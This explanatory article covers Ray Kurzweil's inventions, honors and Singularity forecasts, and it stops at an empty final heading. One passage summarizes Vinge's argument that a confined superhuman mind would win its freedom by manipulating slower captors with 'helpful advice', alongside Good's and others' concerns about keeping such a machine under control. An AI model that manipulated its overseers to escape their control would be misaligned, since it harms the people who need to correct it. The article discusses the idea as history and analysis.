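# Ray Kurzweil: from inventor to advocate of the Singularity at Google

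## Who is Ray Kurzweil, and what does he mean by the Singularity?

Raymond Kurzweil (born 12 February 1948) is an American inventor, entrepreneur and author who has worked at Google since December 2012. He first became known for machines that read print aloud to blind people. He is now better known for forecasting that around 2045 humans will merge with the machines they have built and become vastly more intelligent, which he calls the Singularity. Earlier writers used the word to mean other things, which causes much of the confusion in arguments about him.

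### His life in brief

Kurzweil grew up in Queens, New York. His parents, a conductor and a visual artist, had left Austria shortly before the Second World War. According to PBS's profile *Ray Kurzweil*, he was 15 when he programmed a computer to find patterns in classical music and compose new pieces from them. Longreads reports that he played a short piano piece on the television game show *I've Got a Secret* on 15 February 1965. The panelists had to guess what was unusual about the guest, and a comedian correctly guessed that a computer had written the music. Kurzweil won $200. The same project won first prize at the International Science Fair, though he later rated the compositions as third-rate Mozart.

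While still at school, Kurzweil wrote to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, who invited him to visit the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kurzweil went there to study with Minsky and graduated in 1970 in computer science and literature. As a student he also started a company that used a computer to match high school students with colleges, and sold it to a New York publisher for $100,000 plus royalties. He later founded companies for reading machines (1974), music synthesizers (1982) and speech recognition. In 1999 President Clinton awarded him the National Medal of Technology. Most of these products depend on a computer recognizing patterns, such as printed letters or spoken words, and pattern recognition later became the center of his theory of the mind.

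From 1990 on, Kurzweil wrote books about where computing was heading. Google hired him to work on machine learning and language. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of how people argue about AI's future, gives his title at Google as "AI Visionary".

### The word before Kurzweil

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows beyond every finite limit. The function y = 1/x has one at zero. At x = 0.1 it equals 10, at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000, and it keeps growing as x gets closer to zero. Astrophysicists use the word for the center of a black hole, where density is infinite according to general relativity. An event horizon surrounds the center, and no light escapes from inside it, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there.

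The technological meaning goes back to the 1950s. In a tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about progress speeding up until it seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. The meanings have since multiplied. Fisher and Severini cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories and consider three the most consequential: a horizon nobody can see past, an explosion of machine intelligence, and a merger of human biology with machine intelligence.

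The idea of the Singularity as a horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) forecast the creation of minds greater than human ones and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might happen: a computer might "wake up"; a large network might do so together with its users; interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman; or biologists might improve the brain itself. Vinge argued that people would then have to discard the models they use to predict the future, because the new minds would differ from us about as much as we differ from animals. He thought von Neumann had been talking about ordinary progress going very fast, whereas he himself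 considered superhuman minds essential to the Singularity.

Although a strict horizon would prevent anyone from saying anything about what lies beyond it, Vinge spent much of the paper guessing what life there would be like. Many of his guesses were grim. He considered physical extinction possible, and perhaps not the most frightening possibility. He also did not believe that anyone could safely confine a superhuman mind. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to freedom. He thought building rules into the machine would fail too, since rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able, and competitors would then build the unrestricted version.

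The mathematician Irving John Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, before Kurzweil wrote about the Singularity. Good argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines than any human could, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Those machines could design still better ones, leaving human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the year 2000, which did not happen. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

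The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the loop to a nuclear chain reaction in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found. Suppose each improvement in intelligence leads on average to k further improvements of similar size. One improvement yields k more, those yield k², and so on. If k is 0.9, the chain ends after an average of ten improvements. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing until it reaches physical limits. Good's argument gives strong reason to think that k is above zero, but it doesn't show whether k exceeds 1.

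### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil gave his fullest early statement of the idea in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), whose first chapter, *The Six Epochs*, is online at the Kurzweil Library. The book defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. That definition would also fit Vinge's or Good's ideas, but Kurzweil differs from them in that he expects people to take the technology into their own bodies and brains, and the resulting civilization to still be human.

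In outline, Kurzweil argues that computing power grows exponentially while researchers learn how the brain works by scanning it in ever finer detail. He therefore expects computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, a test a machine passes if judges cannot tell its written conversation from a person's. He thinks this will mark the arrival, in 2029, of what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches humans across the whole range of mental tasks. Like today's computers, these machines could copy skills to one another instantly, and their signals would travel at close to the speed of light, some three million times faster than signals in a nerve. They could also read and rewrite their own source code.

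Kurzweil expects humans to then merge with machines, as billions of nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells, enter the brain through its capillaries and work alongside the neurons. In his account, the biological part of a person's intelligence stays more or less fixed while the machine part at least doubles in power every year. If an implant began with a thousandth of the power of the biological part and doubled yearly, it would match the biological part after about ten years and be about a thousand times as powerful after twenty. By the end of this century, he predicts, the machine part of our intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than an unaided human brain.

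He still calls all of this human, saying that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". This is transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, including death, and Kurzweil is among its best-known advocates. He uses the term "singularitarian" for anyone who understands the Singularity and has thought through what it means for their own life.

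Kurzweil acknowledges that his Singularity is not a mathematical one. An exponential curve, unlike 1/x, has a finite value at every date, however steep it gets. The Singularity is a break in history only for unenhanced people, who cannot keep up. He also compares it to a black hole's event horizon, but finds it "difficult, although not impossible" to look past, and the later chapters of the book describe what he expects beyond it.

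Kurzweil draws on all three ideas at once. *Reinventing Humanity* (2006), his article for the magazine *The Futurist*, combines the "merger of man and machine" with a "sudden explosion in machine intelligence" in a single sentence. This probably explains why careful readers have classified him differently. Fisher and Severini describe his Singularity as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky put him under a separate heading, "accelerating change", whose advocates think technology follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Both descriptions are fair, because Kurzweil uses smooth curves to set his dates and expects the merger to happen then.

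### Why it matters which one is meant

Yudkowsky objected that the milder versions of these ideas support one another but the strong versions contradict one another. If nobody can predict what a superhuman mind will do, then nobody can predict the state of the world in 2099 from a chart of computer speeds. And if machines that design machines set off an intelligence explosion, progress should outpace the old curve, since the researchers would be thinking at the speed of transistors. Kurzweil instead thinks this loop will keep progress on the curve once unaided humans are too slow to do so. His dates depend on this, because he leaves about sixteen years between machines that match us and the Singularity, and an explosion of the kind Good described might need far less time.

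Kurzweil's Singularity differs from Vinge's and Good's in more than its date. In their versions the central problem is control, because people end up sharing the world with something much cleverer than they are. Two terms from the field that grew out of this worry recur in discussions of Kurzweil. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes it as making a system behave according to the values of a particular person, an institution or humanity as a whole. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers in this field often use "singularity" for the intelligence explosion alone. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used "intelligence explosion" and "technological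 singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far beyond all of biological humanity. A reader who knows the term from Kurzweil will picture nearly the reverse, in which humanity itself becomes the superior intelligence and so has no rival to lose control to.

That is the attraction of the merger, and it would be a real answer if the merger went as planned. Closer links between people and computers were one of Vinge's four routes, and he wrote that he had hoped to find them clearly safer than building AI from scratch, but could not conclude that they were. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge added that humans carry millions of years of evolved deadliness into whatever they become, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. In the best outcome he could imagine,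 people became their own successors, while those who stayed unaltered had the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves. Twelve years later Kurzweil forecast something very similar, writing that superhuman intelligences would seem to biological humans to be "our devoted servants".

Kurzweil concedes that merging "does not necessarily alleviate the concern", because some people will want to stay as they are and also stay on top. He also puts the objection into an imaginary dialogue at the end of the chapter. His own character expects the new intelligence to have great respect for its biological heritage, and a machine from 2048 goes further and calls it reverence. A woman from 2004 answers that being a revered pet is not what she had in mind. Kurzweil gives little argument there for expecting this respect.

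Kurzweil writes on the book's website that machine intelligence will match ours and then far surpass it, and that the merger will result. If that order is right, very capable machines will exist for some years before they merge with anyone, and the question of control that Vinge and Good raised will apply during those years.

Kurzweil opens a section of his 2005 book with Good's famous passage but leaves out the words about control, stopping just before the clause about the machine being docile. The quotation site organism.earth cuts the passage at the same place. The omission is small, and it would be unfair to read much into the length of an epigraph when Kurzweil discusses dangers at length elsewhere, but many people first met these ideas through him.

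### The main books

Kurzweil makes his argument in five books. He also wrote three books on diet and longevity between the early 1990s and 2009, and published a novel in 2019. In 2005 he dated his first book to 1989, but the bibliography on his website of collected writings dates it to 1990, as does PBS. The same website once listed 2022 as the publication date for his latest book, which came out in 2024.

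| Year | Book | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | *The Age of Intelligent Machines* | The history of AI, and a forecast that machines will greatly exceed human intelligence in the first half of the 21st century |
| 1999 | *The Age of Spiritual Machines: When Computers Exceed Human Intelligence* | The growing closeness of human and artificial intelligence |
| 2005 | *The Singularity Is Near: When Humans Transcend Biology* | The full case for the merger |
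| 2012 | *How to Create a Mind* | A theory of the neocortex as a hierarchy of pattern recognizers, and how to copy it in machines |
| 2024 | *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* | The sequel to the 2005 book |

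## What did Kurzweil invent, and do his honors support his AI forecasts?

Kurzweil had been starting companies for more than twenty years when his first book came out, and many readers have taken his inventions as a reason to believe his forecasts. His best-known product, the Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976, read ordinary print aloud to blind people.

### How the reading machine worked

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) writes that in 1974, programs that recognized printed letters could handle only one or two special type styles. He founded Kurzweil Computer Products that year to write a program that could read any style, and he says the company succeeded by the end of the year. At that point the program was "a solution in search of a problem". He found the problem when a blind man sitting next to him on a plane told him that his only real handicap was being unable to read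 ordinary print.

Blind readers had access to very little print at the time. James Gashel, an official of the National Federation of the Blind, estimated that only about 350 of the 40,000 books printed each year came out in Braille. His estimate appears in the New York Times article *New library device reads to the blind* (1978), which describes the machine after it arrived at a branch of the New York Public Library. The machine weighed 80 pounds and had 34 keys, including one that made it announce what each of the others did.

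The user slipped a page under a glass cover and pressed a button, and a scanner swept a beam of white light across the print. White paper reflects most of the light and ink reflects very little, so light-sensitive cells could measure the reflection point by point and the machine could record the page as a grid of light and dark dots. Kurzweil's company used a charge-coupled device (CCD) for this, a chip on which each cell collects electric charge in proportion to the light falling on it, then passes the charge along the row to a circuit that converts it to a number. The Computer History Museum has one of these scanners from 1976, and its catalog entry, *Kurzweil Reading Machine OCR scanner*, lists the size as roughly 12 by 19 by 20 inches.

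The computer then had to work out which letter each cluster of dark dots formed, a task called optical character recognition (OCR). The simplest method is to store a picture of every letter and look for the closest match, but an A in one typeface may not closely match an A in another. Kurzweil instead looked for properties that all versions of a letter share. He described them to Campbell (1984), who was reporting on a commercial version of the machine for the New York Times News Service. A capital A has a hole near the top, a wing to the northwest, another to the northeast, and a crossbar. It also has a "southern concavity", a bay between its legs that opens downward, and no concavity to the northeast or northwest. By the same method, an O is a hole with no bays, and a C is a bay open to the east with no hole. Thicker strokes or the small feet on letters in book type don't change these properties.

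Once the machine had identified the letters, it had to work out how to pronounce the words, which is hard in English. Its program contained 1,000 pronunciation rules and 2,000 exceptions. Researchers at Haskins Laboratories, a nonprofit that had worked on reading machines since 1944, used a dictionary instead. Their history of the field, *Evolution of Reading Machines for the Blind* (Cooper, Gaitenby and Nye), describes a laboratory computer that looked up each word in a pronouncing dictionary of more than 150,000 entries. Kurzweil's machine had no room for such a dictionary. *The Kurzweil-National Federation of the Blind Reader* (Gashel, 2006) puts its memory at 64 kilobytes, less than half a byte for each word in the Haskins dictionary. Rules take up far less space, and they also produce a pronunciation for unlisted words, though it may be the wrong one.

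In the last step, the machine sent the string of sounds to a synthesizer, an electronic circuit that generates speech. The voice was the machine's weak point. Frank Perino, a blind library user, was sure its accent was Swedish, then thought it might be German. He complained that it stretched vowels and stressed the wrong syllables, but he learned to run the machine in a few minutes.

Other laboratories had the same trouble with synthetic speech. Cooper and his colleagues at Haskins tested theirs by playing grammatical but meaningless sentences and asking listeners to write down what they heard. Listeners got about 5 percent of the words wrong when a person spoke them and 22 percent when the synthesizer did. For single rhyming words, the error rates were 3 and 8 percent, so the gap widened as the task got harder. That mattered for someone like Perino, who wanted to use the machine for legal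 research.

### Launch, price and use

Kurzweil presented the machine on 13 January 1976, and that evening the newscaster Walter Cronkite used it to speak his sign-off. Stevie Wonder heard about a later television demonstration and took the first production unit home in a taxi.

Few others could afford one. The National Federation of the Blind helped test the machine and found the money for six preproduction units at $50,000 each. Two years after the launch, 15 machines existed. Kurzweil told the New York Times that his company would be making one a week by the summer of 1978 and that mass production would help bring the price down to between $5,000 and $10,000. A later model, the Reading Edge, weighed 25 pounds and cost $6,000, according to the Seattle Public Library.

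Users mostly liked the machines but found limits. Cotter and McCarty (1983), in *Technology for the Handicapped*, described several to librarians but judged that the benefits to visually impaired readers far outweighed them. A contributor to the National Federation of the Blind's *The Optacon*, who had owned a Kurzweil scanner since 1990, found it quick with large blocks of ordinary text but wrote that it had "strong views on what standard print really is". For anything other than full-length books, the contributor still preferred the Optacon, an older device that turns letter shapes into patterns the reader can feel.

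The company also sold the text recognizer without the voice, as the Kurzweil Data Entry Machine. By 1984 the South Carolina legislature was using one to store speeches and the University of Texas Law School was using one to record cases. The National Security Agency admitted to owning "at least one". The model released that February cost $35,000, a third of the previous year's price, and monthly sales rose from about half a dozen to two dozen. An operator had to help train it on unfamiliar typefaces by looking at enlarged images of doubtful letters as text appeared on the screen and typing in what they were.

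### Which of the "firsts" hold up

MIT Technology Review's speaker biography for a 2024 event lists Kurzweil as "the principal inventor" of six firsts. One is the first machine to turn print into speech for blind people, and three are its parts, the CCD flatbed scanner, OCR for any typeface, and the text-to-speech synthesizer. The other two are the first commercially marketed speech recognition software with a large vocabulary and the first music synthesizer that could sound like a grand piano or other orchestral instruments. In his 1999 account, Kurzweil likewise wrote that his company had invented the three technologies combined in the reading machine.

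The text-to-speech claim is wrong as stated. *Klatt's 'History of speech synthesis' Archive of audio clips* (Klatt, 1987), a dated series of recordings by the MIT speech scientist Dennis Klatt, starts its list of fully automatic systems with one that Noriko Umeda and others built in Japan in 1968. Bell Laboratories and Haskins each had one by 1973, and Kurzweil's comes fourth, in 1976. Cooper and colleagues add that the reading machine's synthesizer was the VOTRAX, a commercial product of Federal Screw Works, which Kurzweil's firm combined with existing knowledge about generating speech by rule. The biography may mean the program that turned spelling into sounds, but that program also had several predecessors.

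The claim about the scanner is harder to settle. Some accounts give Bell Laboratories and other institutions part of the credit for both the flatbed scanner and the speech synthesizer. Cooper and colleagues credit Kurzweil's company with building its own "optical recognizer", a term that may or may not include the scanning hardware. Their credit is more convincing because they had reasons to stress earlier work, having spent decades on the same problem and lost their federal funding for it in 1978.

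Kurzweil's strongest technical claim is that his machines could recognize any typeface. But a few machines built for military intelligence, publishing and information retrieval could already read many typefaces in the early 1970s. And if an operator still had to train the 1984 model on each new typeface, "any" was an overstatement. Gashel, a close ally who worked with Kurzweil on a later reader, more modestly credits him with the first "multi-font" system that turned print into speech.

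Kurzweil's reading machine followed a long line of attempts. Fournier d'Albe, an inventor based in Britain, devised the Optophone in 1912. It scanned a line of type with five points of light, each of which sounded its own musical note when it crossed ink. Each letter became a short run of chords that the user had to learn. A gifted student, Mary Jameson, read brief passages at 68 words a minute in 1923, but hardly anyone else came close, and the Haskins researchers later worked out why. An average word has five or six letters and each letter made three or four chords, so reading one word a second meant hearing about 15 to 24 sounds a second. At about 20 a second, separate sounds blur into a buzz. Practice can't overcome that limit, so a useful machine would have to recognize the letters and speak the words.

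Researchers were working on reading machines well before Kurzweil started. Francis Lee joined an MIT group in the mid-1960s to build a machine that would scan text and produce continuous speech. *Sixth Technical Session on Reading Machines for the Blind* (edited by Freiberger, 1966) contains proceedings from a series of meetings that the Veterans Administration was already holding ten years before Kurzweil's launch. By the early 1970s Haskins had a prototype that converted pages to speech, but its recognizer could read only one special typewriter typeface, and a person had to supply the pronunciation of any word missing from the dictionary.

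Cooper and colleagues write that they could easily have replaced that recognizer with one that read many typefaces, but could not justify the rental. Machines for special typefaces cost around $50,000, and more versatile ones about ten times as much. Kurzweil's company offered a complete reading machine, including scanner and voice, for about the price of a recognizer that could read only special type. "First print-to-speech reading machine" is therefore too broad a claim, but he does seem to have been the first to sell one that blind people could use on ordinary books. He did it by building an inexpensive recognizer for many typefaces and buying or adapting much of the rest.

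### The synthesizer, speech recognition and the companies

In 1982, Stevie Wonder complained to Kurzweil that electronic instruments were easy to control but could not match the sound of acoustic ones. This led them to found Kurzweil Music Systems that year with the software developer Bruce Cichowlas, and the K250 synthesizer appeared in 1984.

The K250 played back samples, which are digital recordings of real instruments. A piano is hard to sample because every key sounds different, and each key's waveform changes with how hard it is struck. Robert Moog, the synthesizer pioneer and a consultant to the company, said in 1985 that storing all those recordings in full would take more memory chips than manufacturers made in a year. Kurzweil's engineers compressed the recordings and used amplifiers on playback to restore the rise and fall in loudness that compression had removed. The instrument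 could play twelve notes at once.

Several other companies already sold instruments based on digital samples, including the Fairlight CMI, the Synclavier and the Emulator, so Kurzweil's claim to a first depends on how good the piano sounded. The company claimed in its press material that musicians could not tell it from a real grand piano, but reviewers who tried the comparison were less sure.

Kurzweil started Kurzweil Applied Intelligence around the same time to work on speech recognition, and its first product came out in 1987. The claim that it was a first covers only "commercially marketed", "large-vocabulary" systems, so it could be true even if other groups had working systems earlier.

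| Company | Founded | Main products | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil Computer Products | 1974 | Reading machine, data entry scanners | Xerox invested in 1978 and bought it in 1980; under the name Scansoft it merged with Nuance Communications in 2005 |
| Kurzweil Music Systems | 1982 | K250 and later synthesizers | The South Korean instrument maker Young Chang bought it in 1990; Hyundai acquired Young Chang in 2006 and made Kurzweil chief strategy officer of the music company the next year |
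| Kurzweil Applied Intelligence | About 1982 | Speech recognition | The speech technology company Lernout & Hauspie bought it in 1997 |
| Kurzweil Educational Systems | 1996 | Reading and study software for people with visual impairments or learning disabilities | Lernout & Hauspie bought it and then went bankrupt; Kurzweil and other employees bought it back, and Cambium Learning later acquired it |

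### What the honors were for

Kurzweil's main honors came between 1978 and 2002, and all of them recognized things he had made.

| Year | Honor | Given for |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | Grace Murray Hopper Award, from the Association for Computing Machinery, for an outstanding young computer professional | The Kurzweil Reading Machine |
| 1999 | National Medal of Technology | Computer-based technologies that help people with disabilities |
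| 2001 | Lemelson-MIT Prize ($500,000) | A lifetime of developing technologies to help people with disabilities and to enrich the arts |
| 2001 | Election to the National Academy of Engineering | Applying technology to improve communication between humans and machines |
| 2002 | National Inventors Hall of Fame | The Kurzweil Reading Machine |

Kurzweil received a Technical Grammy in 2015 for the K250. None of these honors was for forecasting. Those in the table also came too early to be a judgment on his full case for the Singularity, which he published in 2005, three years after the last of them.

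An exception is the Arthur C. Clarke Lifetime Achievement Award, which Kurzweil received in 2009 for his work as an inventor and futurist in computer-based technologies. That award does honor his writing about the future, but a lifetime achievement award can recognize a futurist's originality or influence without anyone checking whether the predictions came true.

### From inventor to forecaster

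People connected Kurzweil's scanners with thinking machines before he had written a book. In 1984, Campbell reported that the data entry machine's success had encouraged its developers to think they led one part of a worldwide race to build computers that behave like thinking people. Campbell also pointed out that typists could do the machine's job fairly cheaply.

The MIT Technology Review biography presents Kurzweil's reputations as an inventor and a forecaster together. It opens by calling him an inventor, thinker and futurist with a "thirty-five-year track record of accurate predictions", then lists the six firsts, the medal, the Hall of Fame and twenty-one honorary doctorates. It gives no count of the predictions. It also describes him as a leading developer in AI for 61 years. Counting back from 2024, that period begins in 1963, when he was 15 and wrote his first computer program.

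A 2025 review of his 2024 book, published by the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, openly uses his résumé to support his forecast. After explaining the merger and its 2045 date, the reviewer writes, "I admit this sounds wild, but look at his resume". The reviewer concludes only that we should consider what Kurzweil has to say, and worries that he may be naive about regulation and about governments that use AI to spy on their own people. A good résumé is a fair reason to read someone's book, but it isn't enough to justify believing a date in it.

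Kurzweil says he forecasts because most inventions fail when the timing is wrong and something they depend on is not yet ready. He compares the inventor to a surfer, who has to see a wave coming and catch it. The fuller argument for trusting his AI forecasts builds on this account. It holds that he understands AI because he built machines that recognize patterns, and that his dates for AI deserve trust because he learned to time products by following trends in technology.

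Kurzweil understands pattern recognition, and rivals at Haskins confirm the most important part of that understanding. He also showed judgment in the mid-1970s when he saw that a commercial synthesizer, known methods for generating speech and his own recognizer could be combined into a product. The less of the reading machine he invented himself, the better it shows his talent for combining existing technology. But by his own account he built the recognizer first and found a use for it later, on a plane, so the machine is a poor example of planning a product around a trend.

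The handheld reader is a better example. According to the American Foundation for the Blind, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that blind people could have a portable reading device within four to five years. His company then worked with the National Federation of the Blind to build one, and it reached its first users in March 2006.

According to Gashel, the handheld reader executed about 500 million instructions a second, against 250,000 for the 1976 machine, and was about a thousand times smaller. Speed for a given volume therefore rose two-million-fold over thirty years, doubling about every 17 months. Anyone who knew how much computing the desktop version needed could have extended that trend from 2001 and arrived at roughly Kurzweil's date. He deserves credit for doing so in public, and his forecast is good evidence that he can judge when hardware will be small and cheap enough for a known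 job.

A correct prediction about his own project is weaker evidence of Kurzweil's general forecasting skill, because he could help make it come true. Suppose a gifted forecaster would get such a date right 90 percent of the time, and an ordinary engineer who promised the same date and put a team on it would meet it 70 percent of the time. Someone who started out 50 percent confident that Kurzweil was gifted should be only about 56 percent confident after seeing him succeed. His dates for AGI (2029) and the Singularity (2045), however, depend on thousands of people he does not direct.

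The handheld reader also needed nothing fundamentally new. Software that recognized print and read it aloud already ran on desktop computers, and the remaining work was to fit it and a camera into a 15-ounce device. When Kurzweil published his full argument in 2005, nobody had a program that needed only faster or smaller computers to match human intelligence. He expected research on the brain to show how to write one. His forecast therefore also depends on how quickly neuroscience will advance, and his scanners and medals provide little evidence about that.

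The time spans also differ. Kurzweil could learn within about five years whether he had timed a product well, and adjust the next one. In 2005 he was forecasting 24 and 40 years ahead, too far for many rounds of such correction. Long forecasts can still be right, and a forecaster who follows measured trends has an advantage over one who guesses. But skill at short forecasts does not show skill at long ones, and judging Kurzweil's skill at long forecasts requires checking his old predictions.

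Bill Gates's endorsement avoids some of these problems because it is about forecasting. Gates, who co-founded Microsoft and knows the industry well, called Kurzweil the best at predicting the future of artificial intelligence. But most people predict it badly, so Kurzweil could be the best and still be wrong about the dates that matter most.

Credentials also can't settle whom to believe, because Kurzweil's critics have them too. Those who have criticized his projections include the leading roboticist Rodney Brooks, the computer scientist David Gelernter, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Paul Allen, who founded Microsoft with Bill Gates.

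## How does Kurzweil get from computer trends to 2029 and 2045?

Kurzweil bases his long-range forecasts on a calculation that anyone can repeat. He measures how fast computing has become cheaper and extends the curve, following a rule he calls the law of accelerating returns. He then estimates how much computing a human brain does and finds the year when an affordable machine will match it. He argues separately that the software will be ready by 2029.

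### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil named the law of accelerating returns in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and expanded on it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). There he claims that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. An exponential process multiplies by the same factor in every period, whereas a linear one adds the same amount. In Edge's *WHAT'S YOUR LAW?* (2004), he uses computers as the example. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, engineers were using computers to work out many of the design details, and automated factories built the new machines.

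Kurzweil thinks most forecasters miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concludes that the 21st century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. Counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end gives about 20,500 years, with 20 for the first decade, 40 for the second, and so on. A smoothly rising rate gives about 14,800. The difference hardly matters because nobody can measure a year of progress.

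Computing is a better case because it can be measured in a single unit, and Kurzweil uses calculations per second (cps) per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. In 2001 he plotted 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the 20th century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. On a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, his points curved upward because the growth rate was itself increasing. He calls this double exponential growth.

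Kurzweil agreed with the usual objection that Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, must end. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest, but thought computing power would keep growing exponentially. In his account, each way of building computers follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then fast, then leveling off as it nears its limits. By then engineers have a reason to switch to another technology, and the successive S-curves add up to steady exponential growth. Chips are the fifth technology in his sequence, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected the sixth to be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from tiny carbon cylinders called nanotubes.

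Kurzweil also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that computers add to W at a rate proportional to V. So dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and the solution is an exponential. He then assumes that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. (The final formula in the essay has t² in the exponent, which is slower than a double exponential. His equations do give a double exponential if you solve them correctly.)

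The model depends on the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. If new knowledge instead grew with the square root of computing power, W would grow only as t², and each doubling would take longer than the last. Growth would then stay exponential only while spending also grew exponentially. If new knowledge grew with the square of computing power, W would reach infinity on a definite date, a singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil's curve requires returns close to proportional, and he supports that assumption mainly by pointing to the curve.

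### The six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil extends the law to the whole history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. Each epoch uses the previous epoch's method of handling information to build a new method.

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neurons |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
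| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human technology that has absorbed the methods of biology |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere, reorganized for computing |

The Singularity starts the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth at close to the speed of light, or faster if physics allows it.

Kurzweil calls the Singularity our destiny, which lets him present it as inevitable where more cautious writers call it likely. Fisher and Severini point out how much this adds to a claim about computer hardware. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his ideas, also interprets him as treating the exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is inevitable.

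His evidence for the longer history is a chart of major events, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. One axis shows how long ago each event happened and the other shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line. To show that this did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan. He also used 28 clusters into which the physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events.

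Combining fifteen lists evens out the quirks of each one, but it can't remove the bias they share from recording recent events in finer detail than ancient ones. Life began roughly four billion years ago, and the next event on the chart came two billion years later. The personal computer was nearly thirty years old when the book came out, and the Web had appeared fourteen years after the personal computer. In both cases the gap is about half the event's age. If that ratio holds along the whole line, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present day, which puts the Singularity at about 2005. Someone drawing the same chart in 1900 might well have found that it pointed to 1900.

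### From the brain to 2029

The dates therefore have to come from the trend in computing power. In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain. In 2005 he settled on 10¹⁶, though he allowed up to 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind into a computer.

His predictions for when hardware would match a brain changed little between books. In 1999 he expected a supercomputer to do so in 2009 and a $4,000 machine in 2019. In a 2001 essay, his model gave 2023 for a $1,000 machine, but he also wrote "around 2020". In his 2005 book, he predicted 2010 for supercomputers and about 2020 for a $1,000 machine.

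Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level intelligence. He thought the most promising way to get the software was to copy it from the brain. Researchers could already slice a frozen brain and photograph each layer, and scanners that work from outside the skull were improving. In his view, the best method would be to send nanobots through the brain's capillaries to record each connection up close. In 2001 he expected such nanobots by 2030, and in 2005 he moved his estimate to the 2020s.

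By 2005, Kurzweil was claiming that the resolution of brain scanning doubled every year and that researchers had good models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected a detailed understanding of all of them within two decades and working software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He allowed a few more years to put the pieces together, and so predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The 2029 date depends on software, because by his figures cheap enough hardware would already have been available for about nine years.

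### Why the Singularity comes sixteen years later

Kurzweil again used hardware trends to arrive at 2045, the date by which he expected machine intelligence to dwarf that of all humanity. Ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ cps each make 10²⁶ cps. He expected the world's computers to pass that total in the early 2030s, and $1,000 to buy that much by the mid-2040s. The computer industry already took in more than a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At the mid-2040s price, a trillion dollars' worth of new computers would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains, which is the basis for his claim that we will multiply our intelligence a billionfold.

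Kurzweil is right that even a very large error in his estimate of the brain's computing power would move the date by a modest amount. Suppose computing per dollar doubles every 16 months, so that after 25 years a dollar buys roughly 440,000 times as much. If his estimate is a thousand times too low, computing needs ten more doublings, and the machine that matches a brain arrives about 13 years late. On the steepening curve that he fitted to his 49 machines, the delay is only about eight and a half years.

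The doubling time matters much more. To get from 10¹⁶ cps for $1,000 in 2020 to 10²⁶ in 2045, computing has to become ten billion times cheaper. That takes about 33 doublings in 25 years, or one every nine months. If computing doubled once a year, it would reach that level in about 2053, and with a 16-month doubling time, in about 2064. So the 2045 date depends on the growth rate continuing to rise, as it did on his chart of the 20th century. If growth is exponential but doesn't accelerate, the Singularity would come a decade or two later by Kurzweil's own definition and brain estimate.

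### What the calculation leaves out

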